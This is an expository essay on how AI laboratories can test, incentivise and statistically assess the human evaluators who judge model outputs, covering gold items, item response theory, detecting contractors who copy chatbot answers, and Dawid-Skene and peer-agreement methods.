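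expected correlation between scores = correlation between true skills × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose people take one 50-item test on medicine and another on law, each with a reliability of 0.61. Even if the two tests measure exactly the same skill, the scores will correlate at only 0.61. If they correlate at 0.30, the correlation between the underlying skills is about 0.49. A researcher who relied on the uncorrected 0.30 would underestimate how general the skill is.

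### Specialists and skilled generalists

If general ability can't fully replace knowledge, a laboratory may prefer to hire people from the relevant field. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined how depth of expertise affects judgments of long AI-written research reports in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. The evaluators had advanced degrees and took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports. Their assessments varied with how well they knew the specific topic, so a laboratory that hires by field may get different verdicts from two people with the same degree.

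A different verdict isn't necessarily better, though. The study also had only five evaluators and didn't compare them with skilled generalists from outside the field.

It is also hard to tell who is an expert. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Native English speakers from a crowdsourcing platform who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local students with expertise in English, which was their second language, scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the platform's wording did not make clear that they wanted people with a background in linguistics. The students may also have tried harder, so their lead can't be attributed to knowledge alone.

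On some subjects, nobody can show that specialists judge better, because there is no agreed answer to compare their judgments with. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts, including a senior professor of communications, each made 1,050 ratings of conversations. They mostly agreed, but some of their disagreements were reasonable enough that the researchers advise against treating expert ratings as the truth.

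Research on vision suggests how general ability and knowledge might interact. *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?* (2016) describes a dispute over whether people have a general visual ability. Psychologists had found that memory for faces shared only 6.7% of its variance with memory for abstract art, a correlation of about 0.26, and concluded that recognising faces has little to do with recognising other things. Other researchers replied that people have a general visual ability, but that it shows only once they have enough experience with a category. Nearly everyone has a lifetime of practice with faces, but few people have much experience with abstract art.

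If the same is true of evaluators, a strong reasoner who knows no chemistry will be no better than a weak one at judging chemistry answers, but will become the better judge as both learn the subject. A laboratory with months to prepare could then hire strong reasoners and teach them chemistry, while one that needs judgments next week would do better to hire a chemist.

### Work samples and retesting

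General ability is real, but the argument that some people are good judges across tasks is too weak to justify hiring evaluators on that basis. General ability helped super-recognisers do better than other people on AI faces, but they still performed at about chance. It also helped superforecasters match specialists on most subjects, but not on AI, the subject laboratories care about most. The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that tasks change slowly, because laboratories release new models several times a year.

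After a reasoning test has narrowed the pool of applicants, a laboratory should still give each remaining person a work-sample test, a set of real items from the job, in every subject she will judge. Passing the test on medical answers qualifies her to judge only medical answers.

The laboratory should then retest its evaluators with outputs from each new generation of models, and include some older items to help explain any drop in scores. If an evaluator still does well on the old items but badly on the new ones, the clues she relies on have probably gone out of date, and a new lesson may help. If she does badly on both, she may be tired or careless.

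A short retest is enough to detect a collapse in skill. Suppose an evaluator used to catch 93% of failures and now catches only 17%, about the same drop as Annotator 3's. Given ten real failures from the new model, she would almost certainly miss at least five. An evaluator who still caught 93% would miss that many in only about one in 3,000 retests. Detecting a drop from 93% to 85% would take far more items.

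## How should evaluators be tested against known answers?

A work-sample test needs gold items, and the results from Balsdon's students suggest that the best source of them is the job itself. A laboratory can take real preference comparisons or transcripts and establish the answers with checks that evaluators have no time for, such as running the code, looking up every cited case or paying a chemist to spend an hour on one response. It can also plant a single error in a good response, so it knows from the start which version is worse.

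An entry test can consist entirely of gold items. Once an evaluator starts work, the laboratory has to hide gold items among ordinary ones, or she will save her effort for the gold items. They should match ordinary items in length, layout and mix of subjects. If every evaluator gets the same gold items but each ordinary item goes to only one person, two evaluators who compare notes will know that any item they both saw is gold. Sending some ordinary items to several people removes this clue.

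Evaluators eventually learn the answers to even well-hidden gold items. If accuracy rises on old gold items but not on new ones, people have probably learned the old answers, and the laboratory should retire those items. It needs a steady supply of new ones, because evidence about each evaluator accumulates slowly when gold items are hidden among ordinary work. If one item in 20 is gold, an evaluator has to judge 2,000 items to produce 100 answers that the laboratory can score.

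### An easy item and a hard item

Two gold items can both have correct answers and still be useful for different people. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes this with a formula for the chance that a person answers an item correctly:

chance of a right answer = *c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) applies this formula to people who label data. *θ* is the person's ability, and *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The guessing rate, *c*, is 0.5 when there are two possible responses. Discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability.

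An easy item might pair two summaries, one of which gets the date of a meeting wrong. A hard item might pair two legal answers, the better-written of which reverses who has to prove the claim. In the table, 0 is average ability and each unit is one standard deviation. Both items have a discrimination of 2, and the difficulty is −1.5 for the easy item and +1.5 for the hard one.

| Evaluator's ability | Right on the easy item | Right on the hard item |
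|---|---|---|
| −2 | 63% | 50% |
| −1 | 87% | 50% |
| +1 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| +2 | nearly 100% | 87% |

The easy item separates the two weak evaluators but not the two strong ones, who both get it right. On the hard item, both weak evaluators guess, and the strong ones differ by 24 percentage points. A laboratory needs easy items to screen out careless applicants and hard items to find its best evaluators.

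Difficulty alone doesn't make an item useful. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), people tried to pick out AI-generated music and answered only 34% of the questions correctly, but the questions barely separated good listeners from bad ones. The questions worked much better when the two pieces in a pair were similar, perhaps because listeners then had fewer irrelevant differences to go by. Gold items made by planting one error in an otherwise identical response may have the same advantage.

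The method can also expose mistakes in the answer key. If people who do well on the rest of the test tend to get an item wrong while weak evaluators get it right, the key may be wrong on that item. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses AI models' answers to look for faulty benchmark items in this way. However, if most of the key shares one bias, the few unbiased items will look faulty.

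Estimating an item's difficulty and discrimination well usually takes answers from hundreds of people. A laboratory with 30 evaluators can instead rank them by their scores on the other items, then compare how often the top and bottom thirds get that item right.

### How many items?

Suppose a laboratory wants to hire people who are right 90% of the time and reject those who are right 80% of the time. It accepts that 5% of the 80% evaluators will pass by luck, and it wants 80% of the 90% evaluators to pass. The number of items it needs is roughly:

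*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 83

The square roots measure how much luck affects each kind of evaluator's score. In a bell curve, 5% of scores are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and 20% are more than 0.842 below it. With a pass mark of 73 out of 83, about 4% of evaluators who are right 80% of the time would pass, as would about 79% of those who are right 90% of the time.

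A shorter test does much worse. With 20 items and a pass mark of 19, 7% of the weaker group would pass, but only 39% of the stronger group would. Smaller differences in skill need far longer tests. Telling an evaluator who is 80% accurate from one who is 85% accurate takes about 368 items.

The laboratory can shorten the 83-item test by stopping when an applicant makes an eleventh mistake, since the applicant can no longer pass. This doesn't change who passes, but it cuts the average length to about 55 items for an evaluator who answers 80% of items correctly.

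A laboratory can save more by deciding after each answer whether it has enough evidence. An evaluator with 80% accuracy is twice as likely as one with 90% accuracy to get an item wrong, but the 90% evaluator is only 1.125 times as likely to get it right, so about six right answers balance one mistake. The laboratory could give one point for a right answer, take away six for a wrong one, hire anyone who reaches +24 and reject anyone who falls to −13 or below. An applicant would then pass by getting the first 24 items right, or fail by getting the first three wrong.

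Under these rules, 4.5% of evaluators with 80% accuracy and 82% of those with 90% accuracy would pass. The second figure is slightly better than with the 83-item test. The test would take an average of 33 items for the weaker group and 56 for the stronger. Some applicants would need more than 83, so the laboratory also has to set a maximum. Testing in stages also means that most applicants see fewer gold items and so have fewer to share with others.

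### Paying people to pass

An entry test shows what an applicant can do when she tries. Once hired, she may get the same pay for careful work as for clicking at random, and the laboratory can't see how hard she works. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse this as a contract between an employer and a worker who can shirk. The employer pays a fixed amount, plus a bonus if the worker's answers to some gold items pass a check. The worker knows the rule and chooses the effort that suits her best.

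In one version of the model, an evaluator judges some items carefully and picks at random on the others. If the gold items have clear answers, someone who is careful on 80% of items will get about 90% right, because she will also guess correctly on half of the rest. The laboratory can therefore use her score to estimate the share of items she judges carefully.

If an evaluator's effort never changed, a longer check would soon remove nearly all the luck from her result. If a 25-item check wrongly failed her 10% of the time, a 100-item check with the same percentage needed to pass would wrongly fail her only about 0.5% of the time. But when hard work makes the bonus almost certain, she can work less and still expect to get it. So she will reduce her effort until her true performance is close to the pass mark, where luck matters again. To keep her performance at the level it wants, the laboratory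 has to move the pass mark closer to that level as the check gets longer.

Liu and colleagues prove that, because of this, the variance of the pass-or-fail result can fall as slowly as 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold items. At that rate, going from 25 items to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of only about 2.4. The laboratory must pay more to people who dislike gambling with their pay, to make up for the remaining luck. Paying in proportion to the gold score would shrink the laboratory's loss faster, at a rate of 1/*n*, but the researchers prefer a pass mark because it gives firmer control over effort. They recommend using between a few tens of gold items and a hundred, partly because evaluators can more easily defeat a check with only a few.

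They also tested two kinds of gold item on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person judged which of two responses was safer nine times, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold items right. Half the people saw gold items that looked like all the others, while the rest saw the same two items with an added instruction such as "please select Response 2 to get the bonus".

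| Gold items | Accuracy on the other seven items: passed both | Accuracy on the other seven items: failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking items separated good work from bad slightly better, by 11 points compared with 7. With so few people and only seven items each, that difference could easily be luck. The experiment also doesn't show whether a bonus makes people work harder, because everyone could earn one.

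To find gold items cheaply, Liu and colleagues picked the comparisons a reward model was most certain about. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. Such items are good for catching people who aren't paying attention, but they do little to identify the best evaluators, because nearly everyone who reads them will get them right. Laboratories therefore also need gold items that are hard to judge but whose answers are certain once checked. A reward model's certainty also comes from earlier evaluators' choices, including their shared biases, so it makes sense to have experts review the candidate items, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

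### Who writes the answer key?

The experts who review gold items make mistakes too, and a test like OpenAI's screen for InstructGPT favors applicants who make the same ones. If the answer key is wrong on a tenth of the items, someone who is always right will score 90%, while someone who makes exactly the researchers' mistakes will score 100%.

Even random mistakes in the answer key also make a test less efficient. If a tenth of the key is wrong, the 80% evaluator can expect to score 74% and the 90% evaluator 82%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to eight, and the test needs about 171 items instead of 83.

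On the most difficult judgments, experts often disagree with answer keys written by other careful experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test of how well AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that experienced researchers agree with 77% of the test's labels. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and most of the others did no better than chance.

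Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The proposals came in groups of three that addressed the same question, and four researchers judged each group. Each researcher first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and rating their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

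At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, but when people still felt strongly confident in a judgment afterwards, they agreed with the researchers in the other pair 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 comparisons, each labeled by a single researcher.

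To get the 77% figure, they randomly drew one score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The two scores in a comparison could therefore come from different people, one of whom might mark more harshly. When a single researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covered only 50 of the 92 comparisons. Both figures are for the clearest cases, and an evaluator's ordinary work would include many comparisons like those the researchers threw out.

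If two equally accurate researchers make independent mistakes and agree on 77% of two-way choices, each is right about 87% of the time, not 77%. Even an evaluator who never made a mistake would then score only about 87% against one researcher's labels. A typical expert would be expected to score 77%, and would reach 73 out of 83 only about 1% of the time. A laboratory that uses such a key should first give the test to trusted experts who did not write it, then set the pass mark by their scores.

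Baig and colleagues also classified the causes of disagreement from recordings of the discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of earlier work. Discussion can settle disputes like these, and the items may then make good gold items. But in 23% of cases the researchers expected techniques or future AI systems to behave differently, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. If the answer key took one side in those disputes, it would test whether applicants share the outlook of the person who wrote it.

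A low score can also come from misunderstanding the task. Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the labels when the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Before rejecting an applicant with a similar pattern, a laboratory could explain the instruction again and retest her.

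### Evaluators who ask a chatbot

A gold item tests an evaluator only if the answer is her own. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors were fired for using AI to do their work on OpenAI's models. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A laboratory gains nothing by paying a person to copy a model's opinion, because it can get that opinion directly at far lower cost. Copying also undermines panels, since if three of five members copy the same model, its answer becomes the majority.

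Nobody has published how often laboratories' contractors use AI to do their work. The best evidence on online workers in general comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. They had used it for 1% of the submissions, although 68% of them had used it for at least one. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

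The true figure could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. Longer and better-paid tasks were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which is worrying for laboratories that pay professionals to spend an hour on one comparison.

The rate of AI use can differ enormously between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same survey on two platforms in mid-2025 and flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as likely AI users. All respondents had an approval rate above 98% from earlier customers, so this common entry requirement did not screen out the likely AI users. Approval seems to mean little on Prolific too, where customers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found.

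Some popular checks for AI use don't work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers with experience of crowdsourced writing. Of these, 44 had seen AI-written answers, and most of the 44 took unusually fast work as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes against six. Mouse clicks did not distinguish them either. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that AI-text detectors are meant for long passages, not short survey answers. Under an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers of contractors' work may not use such detectors and must judge the overall pattern instead.

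Records of copying and pasting worked better. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question. They also asked people directly whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Nobody on Prolific admitted using it, but 39% of the Mechanical Turk workers did, and the paste records had already flagged most of them. The researchers had no proof of who had used AI, so it's uncertain how accurate these checks were. Blocking paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of respondents then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

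None of this helps much with a preference comparison, where an evaluator can read a model's choice on one screen and click A or B on another. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions they identified included such choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's own AI detector doesn't cover. Ordinary gold items may not help either, because a good model will get many of them right. The items that a reward model is most certain about are probably the worst for detecting AI use.

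A laboratory can instead use gold items that popular chatbots get wrong. Someone who answers 80% of these items correctly without help would almost always get at least five out of ten, while someone who copies one of those chatbots would get hardly any. The laboratory would have to replace the items whenever the chatbots improved.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs no gold items. The laboratory has a model answer the same questions, then measures agreement between evaluators separately on the items where the model chose A and those where it chose B. Two people who both read the responses tend to reject the model's choice on the same items. A person who copies the model doesn't share this pattern, so her agreement with her colleagues within each group is close to chance.

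The researchers tested the method by replacing some evaluators in real datasets with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On preference comparisons, the method separated cheats from real evaluators with an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for the alternatives. It works best if the laboratory uses the same model that the cheats copy.

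Even at 0.85, a randomly chosen cheat would look more honest than a randomly chosen real evaluator about 15% of the time. A bad result therefore justifies watching the evaluator judge a few new items in person or on a video call, but not dismissing her.

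## How can skill be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

Even without gold items, a laboratory can learn something about each person's accuracy by having several people judge the same items and checking who agrees with whom. Accurate people tend to agree with one another, while someone who guesses on yes-or-no items agrees with everyone about half the time.

### Three agreement rates

Suppose three evaluators judge the same yes-or-no items without consulting one another. Half the items have the answer yes, and each evaluator is as accurate on those as on the rest. For each evaluator, let

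*a* = 2 × accuracy − 1

*a* is 0 for someone who guesses, 1 for someone who is always right, and −1 for someone who is always wrong.

Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, their expected agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = (1 + *a*₁*a*₂) ÷ 2

If we count yes as +1 and no as −1, the expected correlation between their answers is *a*₁*a*₂. This correlation equals twice their agreement rate minus one, so a laboratory can calculate it without knowing any right answers.

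Suppose the first and second evaluators agree on 66% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%.

1. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives *a*₁*a*₂ = 0.32, *a*₁*a*₃ = 0.16 and *a*₂*a*₃ = 0.08.
2. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves *a*₁² = 0.32 × 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 0.64, so *a*₁ = 0.8.
3. Then *a*₂ = 0.32 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4, and *a*₃ = 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2.
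4. Accuracy is (1 + *a*) ÷ 2, so the three evaluators are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, because the agreement between two people doesn't change if both reverse all their answers. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) rules out these lower accuracies by assuming that the average evaluator is right more than half the time.

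If that assumption holds, even a saboteur's answers can be useful. If someone like the contractor in Cox's report deliberately picked the worse response on 90% of items, the method would estimate that person's accuracy at 10%, and the laboratory could reverse their answers.

The calculation needs a lot of items. Even with 1,000, luck typically moves the third agreement rate by about 1.6 percentage points. If that rate came out at 52% instead of 54%, the first evaluator's estimated accuracy would be 107%, which is impossible. The estimate is unstable because the calculation divides by a small number. It is steadier when all three evaluators are fairly accurate.

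Red-team verdicts also violate the assumption that people are equally accurate on harmful and harmless transcripts. Suppose 4% of transcripts contain a failure, and three bored evaluators mark every transcript harmless. Because they always agree, the calculation gives each of them an accuracy of 100%. They are right 96% of the time but catch none of the failures. To avoid this, a laboratory has to estimate hit rates and false-alarm rates separately.

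### The Dawid-Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method for estimating skill without known answers in 1979. Their model assigns each evaluator a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each possible answer for each true answer. For yes-or-no verdicts, her hit rate and false-alarm rate determine the whole table.

If we knew the right answers, we could count each evaluator's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the most likely answers. We know neither, so the method alternates between the two. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, describe the steps:

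1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the answers.
2. Estimate each evaluator's error rates as if those answers were correct.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose five evaluators judge ten transcripts. In the table, F means an evaluator called the transcript a failure, and a dash means she called it harmless.

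| Transcript | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | – | – | F |
| 2 | F | F | – | F | – | F |
| 3 | F | F | – | – | F | F |
| 4 | F | F | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | F | – | – | – |
| 6 | – | – | – | F | – | – |
| 7 | – | – | – | – | F | – |
| 8, 9 and 10 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

In round one, the majority vote labels transcripts 1 to 3 as failures and the other seven as harmless. By those labels, A and B each flagged all three failures, while C, D and E each flagged one. Each of the five also flagged one harmless transcript.

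Now take transcript 4, which only A and B flagged. For each possible answer, we multiply how common that answer is by the chance that each evaluator would respond as she did:

failure: 0.3 × 1 × 1 × (2/3)³ ≈ 0.089

harmless: 0.7 × (1/7)² × (6/7)³ ≈ 0.009

The probability of a failure is 0.089 ÷ (0.089 + 0.009), or about 91%, so the method overturns the majority. The other nine answers stay the same.

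**Round two** starts with four failures and six harmless transcripts. A and B flagged all four failures and none of the harmless transcripts. C, D and E each flagged one failure and one harmless transcript. For transcript 4, the figures are now 0.4 × (3/4)³ ≈ 0.169 for a failure and 0 for harmless. No answer changes, so the method stops.

This example uses the faster version by Sinha and colleagues, which treats the most likely answer for each transcript as certain before the next round. The original method keeps the 91% probability, and after the second round gives transcript 4 a 99.8% probability of being a failure. In their experiments, the faster version was up to almost eight times faster than the original, with similar accuracy.

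Two votes could outweigh three because C, D and E call most transcripts harmless, whether or not they contain a failure. By the final estimates, each of them says "harmless" for 75% of failures and 83% of harmless transcripts, so that answer provides almost no information about which kind a transcript is. A single accuracy score of six out of ten would not show this.

The method's certainty about transcript 4 is unjustified, since six harmless transcripts can't prove that A and B never raise false alarms. Once an estimated accuracy reaches 0% or 100%, it can also get stuck there in later rounds. Gao and Zhou therefore keep the estimates slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%.

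The method can also provably succeed when most of the crowd is guessing. Suppose two of 11 evaluators are always right and the other nine flip coins. The majority vote is right only about 75% of the time. But the two good evaluators always agree with each other, while every other pair agrees about half the time, so with enough items the method can identify them.

### One accuracy or a full table?

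If evaluators grade severity on a five-point scale, a full confusion matrix requires estimating 20 separate error rates for each person. Some grades may be so rare that an evaluator has seen only a handful of examples. The "one-coin" version of the model estimates a single accuracy for each person and assumes she is equally good at recognising every category.

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two versions on 3,177 short pieces of text from 200 scientific abstracts. Mechanical Turk workers sorted the pieces into five categories, such as method and finding, giving each piece 20 labels. The researchers removed workers who seemed careless and measured accuracy against a biomedical expert's labels. With the better of the two screen designs, majority voting was right 49.0% of the time, the full model 63.7% and the one-parameter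 version 81.5%.

He and colleagues suggest that the simpler, one-parameter version did well because the dataset was small. The full model had particular trouble with the rare category "other". Only 5% of the pieces it assigned to that category belonged there, compared with 100% for the simpler version.

The full model is better when people are much worse at recognising one answer than another and there is enough data to measure the difference. Zheng, Li and colleagues found this in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017), which compared 17 methods on five datasets. In one dataset, workers decided whether two product descriptions referred to the same item. They were good at rejecting false matches but bad at confirming true ones, because a single difference shows that two products are not the same, while a worker has to check every feature to be sure that they are.

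Only 12% of the pairs were true matches, so the researchers used the F1 score, which is high only when a method finds most of the true matches and reports few false ones. The full model scored 71.6%, a method that estimated a single accuracy for each worker scored 63.6%, and majority voting scored 59.1%. Red-team verdicts may resemble this task, since an evaluator can fail a long transcript after finding one bad passage but must read all of it to clear it.

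No method was best on all five datasets. On the two with yes-or-no questions, the full model made about 40% fewer errors than majority voting. When workers judged how relevant documents were, the full model was right 61.3% of the time and majority voting 54.2%. The method that estimates a single accuracy for each worker was right only 48.2% of the time, so weighting workers badly can give less accurate answers than counting their votes equally.

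On a dataset about adult content, all the methods scored between 35% and 37%, and accuracy stopped rising after about five answers per item. Many of the workers probably made the same mistakes. When people rated emotions on a scale from −100 to 100, a plain average had the smallest error of the five methods that could handle numeric ratings.

Zheng and colleagues recommend Dawid-Skene as a robust default for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. If each question receives more than about 20 answers, they consider majority voting good enough for someone who wants a simple method.

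### How many items does the model need?

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested how well Dawid-Skene works with few items, using language models rather than people as judges. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five from a set of ten models, combined each panel's ratings, and correlated the results with human ratings.

| Material rated | Plain average, 50 items | Dawid-Skene, 50 items | Plain average, all items | Dawid-Skene, all items |
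|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (1,600) | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.543 | 0.561 |
| Dialogue replies (360) | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.717 |
| Translations (19,725) | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.434 | 0.438 |

The plain average was better than Dawid-Skene on all three benchmarks with 50 items, but Dawid-Skene was better on the full sets, by less than 0.02 each time. For dialogue replies, Dawid-Skene overtook the average somewhere between 50 and 360 items.

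Dawid-Skene ignores that a rating of 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. Ahn's method, AGORA, uses the order of the scale, so on a five-point scale it needs only five numbers per judge instead of 20. It beat Dawid-Skene and the plain average in all six comparisons.

The number of items a weighting method needs also depends on how much the judges differ. Ahn gives the example of five judges whose ratings correlate with true quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. In a simplified model of ratings, estimated weights have a 50% chance of beating the plain average with 23 items and a 90% chance with 53. Dawid-Skene would probably need more items, because it has more error rates to estimate.

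If the differences between the judges were twice as large, about a quarter as many items would be enough. If all the judges were equally good, the plain average would be the best method, and estimated weights could only add noise. So a laboratory that has already screened its evaluators strictly may gain little from weighting them.

On 50 items, the much simpler method of dropping the judge who agrees least with the others and averaging the rest also beat Dawid-Skene on all three benchmarks.

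### Scoring people by their peers

That rule uses agreement with other evaluators as a sign of accuracy. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) shows why this often works. If evaluators make independent mistakes and the others are right more than half the time on average, a more accurate evaluator can be expected to agree with them more often.

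The three evaluators with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% agree with the other two an average of 62%, 60% and 56% of the time. These averages put them in the right order but make the differences in accuracy look much smaller than they are. Average agreement is therefore better for ranking people than for estimating how accurate they are.

Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on four sets of judgments with known answers:

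| Judges | Task | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 images of skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of a general-knowledge panel | Which of two cities is larger, 1,000 questions | 0.84 |

Accurate people gave similar answers, while inaccurate people made different mistakes. Similarity and accuracy were measured on the same cases, so these correlations don't by themselves show that similarity predicts later performance. But the researchers also selected people by how similar their answers were to others' on some cases, then tested them on different cases. The selected people did substantially better than average, even when the selection used only a few cases.

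In forecasting, similarity scores can let an employer assess people months before the outcomes are known. In 2017, Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed "proxy" scores, which compare a forecast with a stand-in for the outcome, such as the crowd's average forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and the crowd's average is 80%. Her squared distance from the crowd is 0.01, and an employer can calculate it the same day. If the crowd is not biased in one direction, forecasters with small distances should tend to have good Brier scores once the outcomes are known.

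In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) tested scores of this kind in an experiment where everyone forecast the same events at the same times, so nobody could look better by waiting for more news. The scores identified skilled forecasters before any outcome was known. Small groups chosen by these scores, and even single forecasters, later came close to the accuracy of much larger crowds.

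Kurvers and colleagues distinguish "kind" cases, where most people are right, from "wicked" cases, where most people are wrong. Similarity to the crowd no longer goes with accuracy on wicked cases, so a laboratory that selects only for similarity could end up with a team that handles ordinary transcripts well but misses the failures that nearly everyone misses.

### When the minority is right

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that can find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the answer that is "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people give it than the group predicted.

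Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty-five say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state. Thirty-five know the capital is Harrisburg and say no.

Those who say yes see little reason for anyone to disagree, so they predict on average that 80% of people will say yes. Those who say no know that many people make this mistake, and they predict 75%. The average prediction is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 75%, or about 78%. Only 65% said yes, so "no" is more popular than people predicted, and it is the right answer.

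The method works here because people who know the right answer also know about the common mistake, while people who make the mistake don't realise it is one. An evaluator who knows that neat formatting impresses her colleagues could likewise predict that they will choose the neater of two answers. If more people reject that answer than the group predicted, the laboratory has a reason to check it.

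The method can also favor a false answer. If 5% of people hold an eccentric false belief but the group predicts that only 2% do, that belief is surprisingly popular. A panel of three is also far too small, because one vote changes the result by 33 percentage points. Each person must give a second answer for every item, which adds to the cost.

### A shared misconception

Dawid-Skene and similarity scores both assume that people make mistakes independently. Ruth and Omar don't, because they both prefer long, neat answers and so misjudge the same three of ten pairs. They agree with each other on all ten, but each agrees with Ines, who is more accurate, on only five.

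Ruth and Omar always agree, so twice their agreement rate minus one is 1. Each of them agrees with Ines half the time, which gives 0. If Ruth and Omar are each assumed to be more than 50% accurate, these numbers fit only if both are 100% accurate and Ines is 50% accurate. Ines is therefore estimated to be no better than chance, despite being the most accurate of the three. Dawid-Skene reaches the same estimates because it starts from the majority vote, which Ruth and Omar always win. A similarity score also ranks Ines last.

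Collecting more judgments wouldn't fix this. If the three judged 10,000 pairs with the same pattern, the estimates would become more precise but stay wrong. Two people who share a misconception look exactly like two experts among guessers, and A and B in the ten-transcript example may be such a pair. If both learned the same wrong rule about what counts as a failure, the majority was right about transcript 4 and the model was wrong to overturn it.

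Kurvers and colleagues found in simulations that similarity usually remains a useful sign of accuracy when everyone's decisions are equally correlated. But they warn that it can fail when some groups' decisions are more strongly correlated than others, as Ruth's and Omar's are. Gao and Zhou note that wrong assumptions affect Dawid-Skene more than majority voting.

A few gold items can reveal the problem. Suppose a laboratory knows the right answers to 20 pairs chosen at random. If Ruth is right 70% of the time, she has about a 96% chance of getting at least three wrong. If she were right 99% of the time, that chance would be only about 1 in 1,000. So if she does get at least three wrong, the laboratory can be confident that the model's estimate for her is wrong.

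But the laboratory should estimate Ruth's error rates from the gold items alone, then hold those rates fixed when it estimates the other answers. If it adds the gold items to 980 other pairs and estimates everything together, her estimated accuracy will still be about 99%, because the model counts all 980 unchecked majority votes as correct.

The laboratory should also check whether people miss the same items. Ruth and Omar would miss the same six or so of the 20 gold items. If their mistakes were independent, they would share only about two. Because their mistakes overlap this much, the laboratory can count the pair as one vote.

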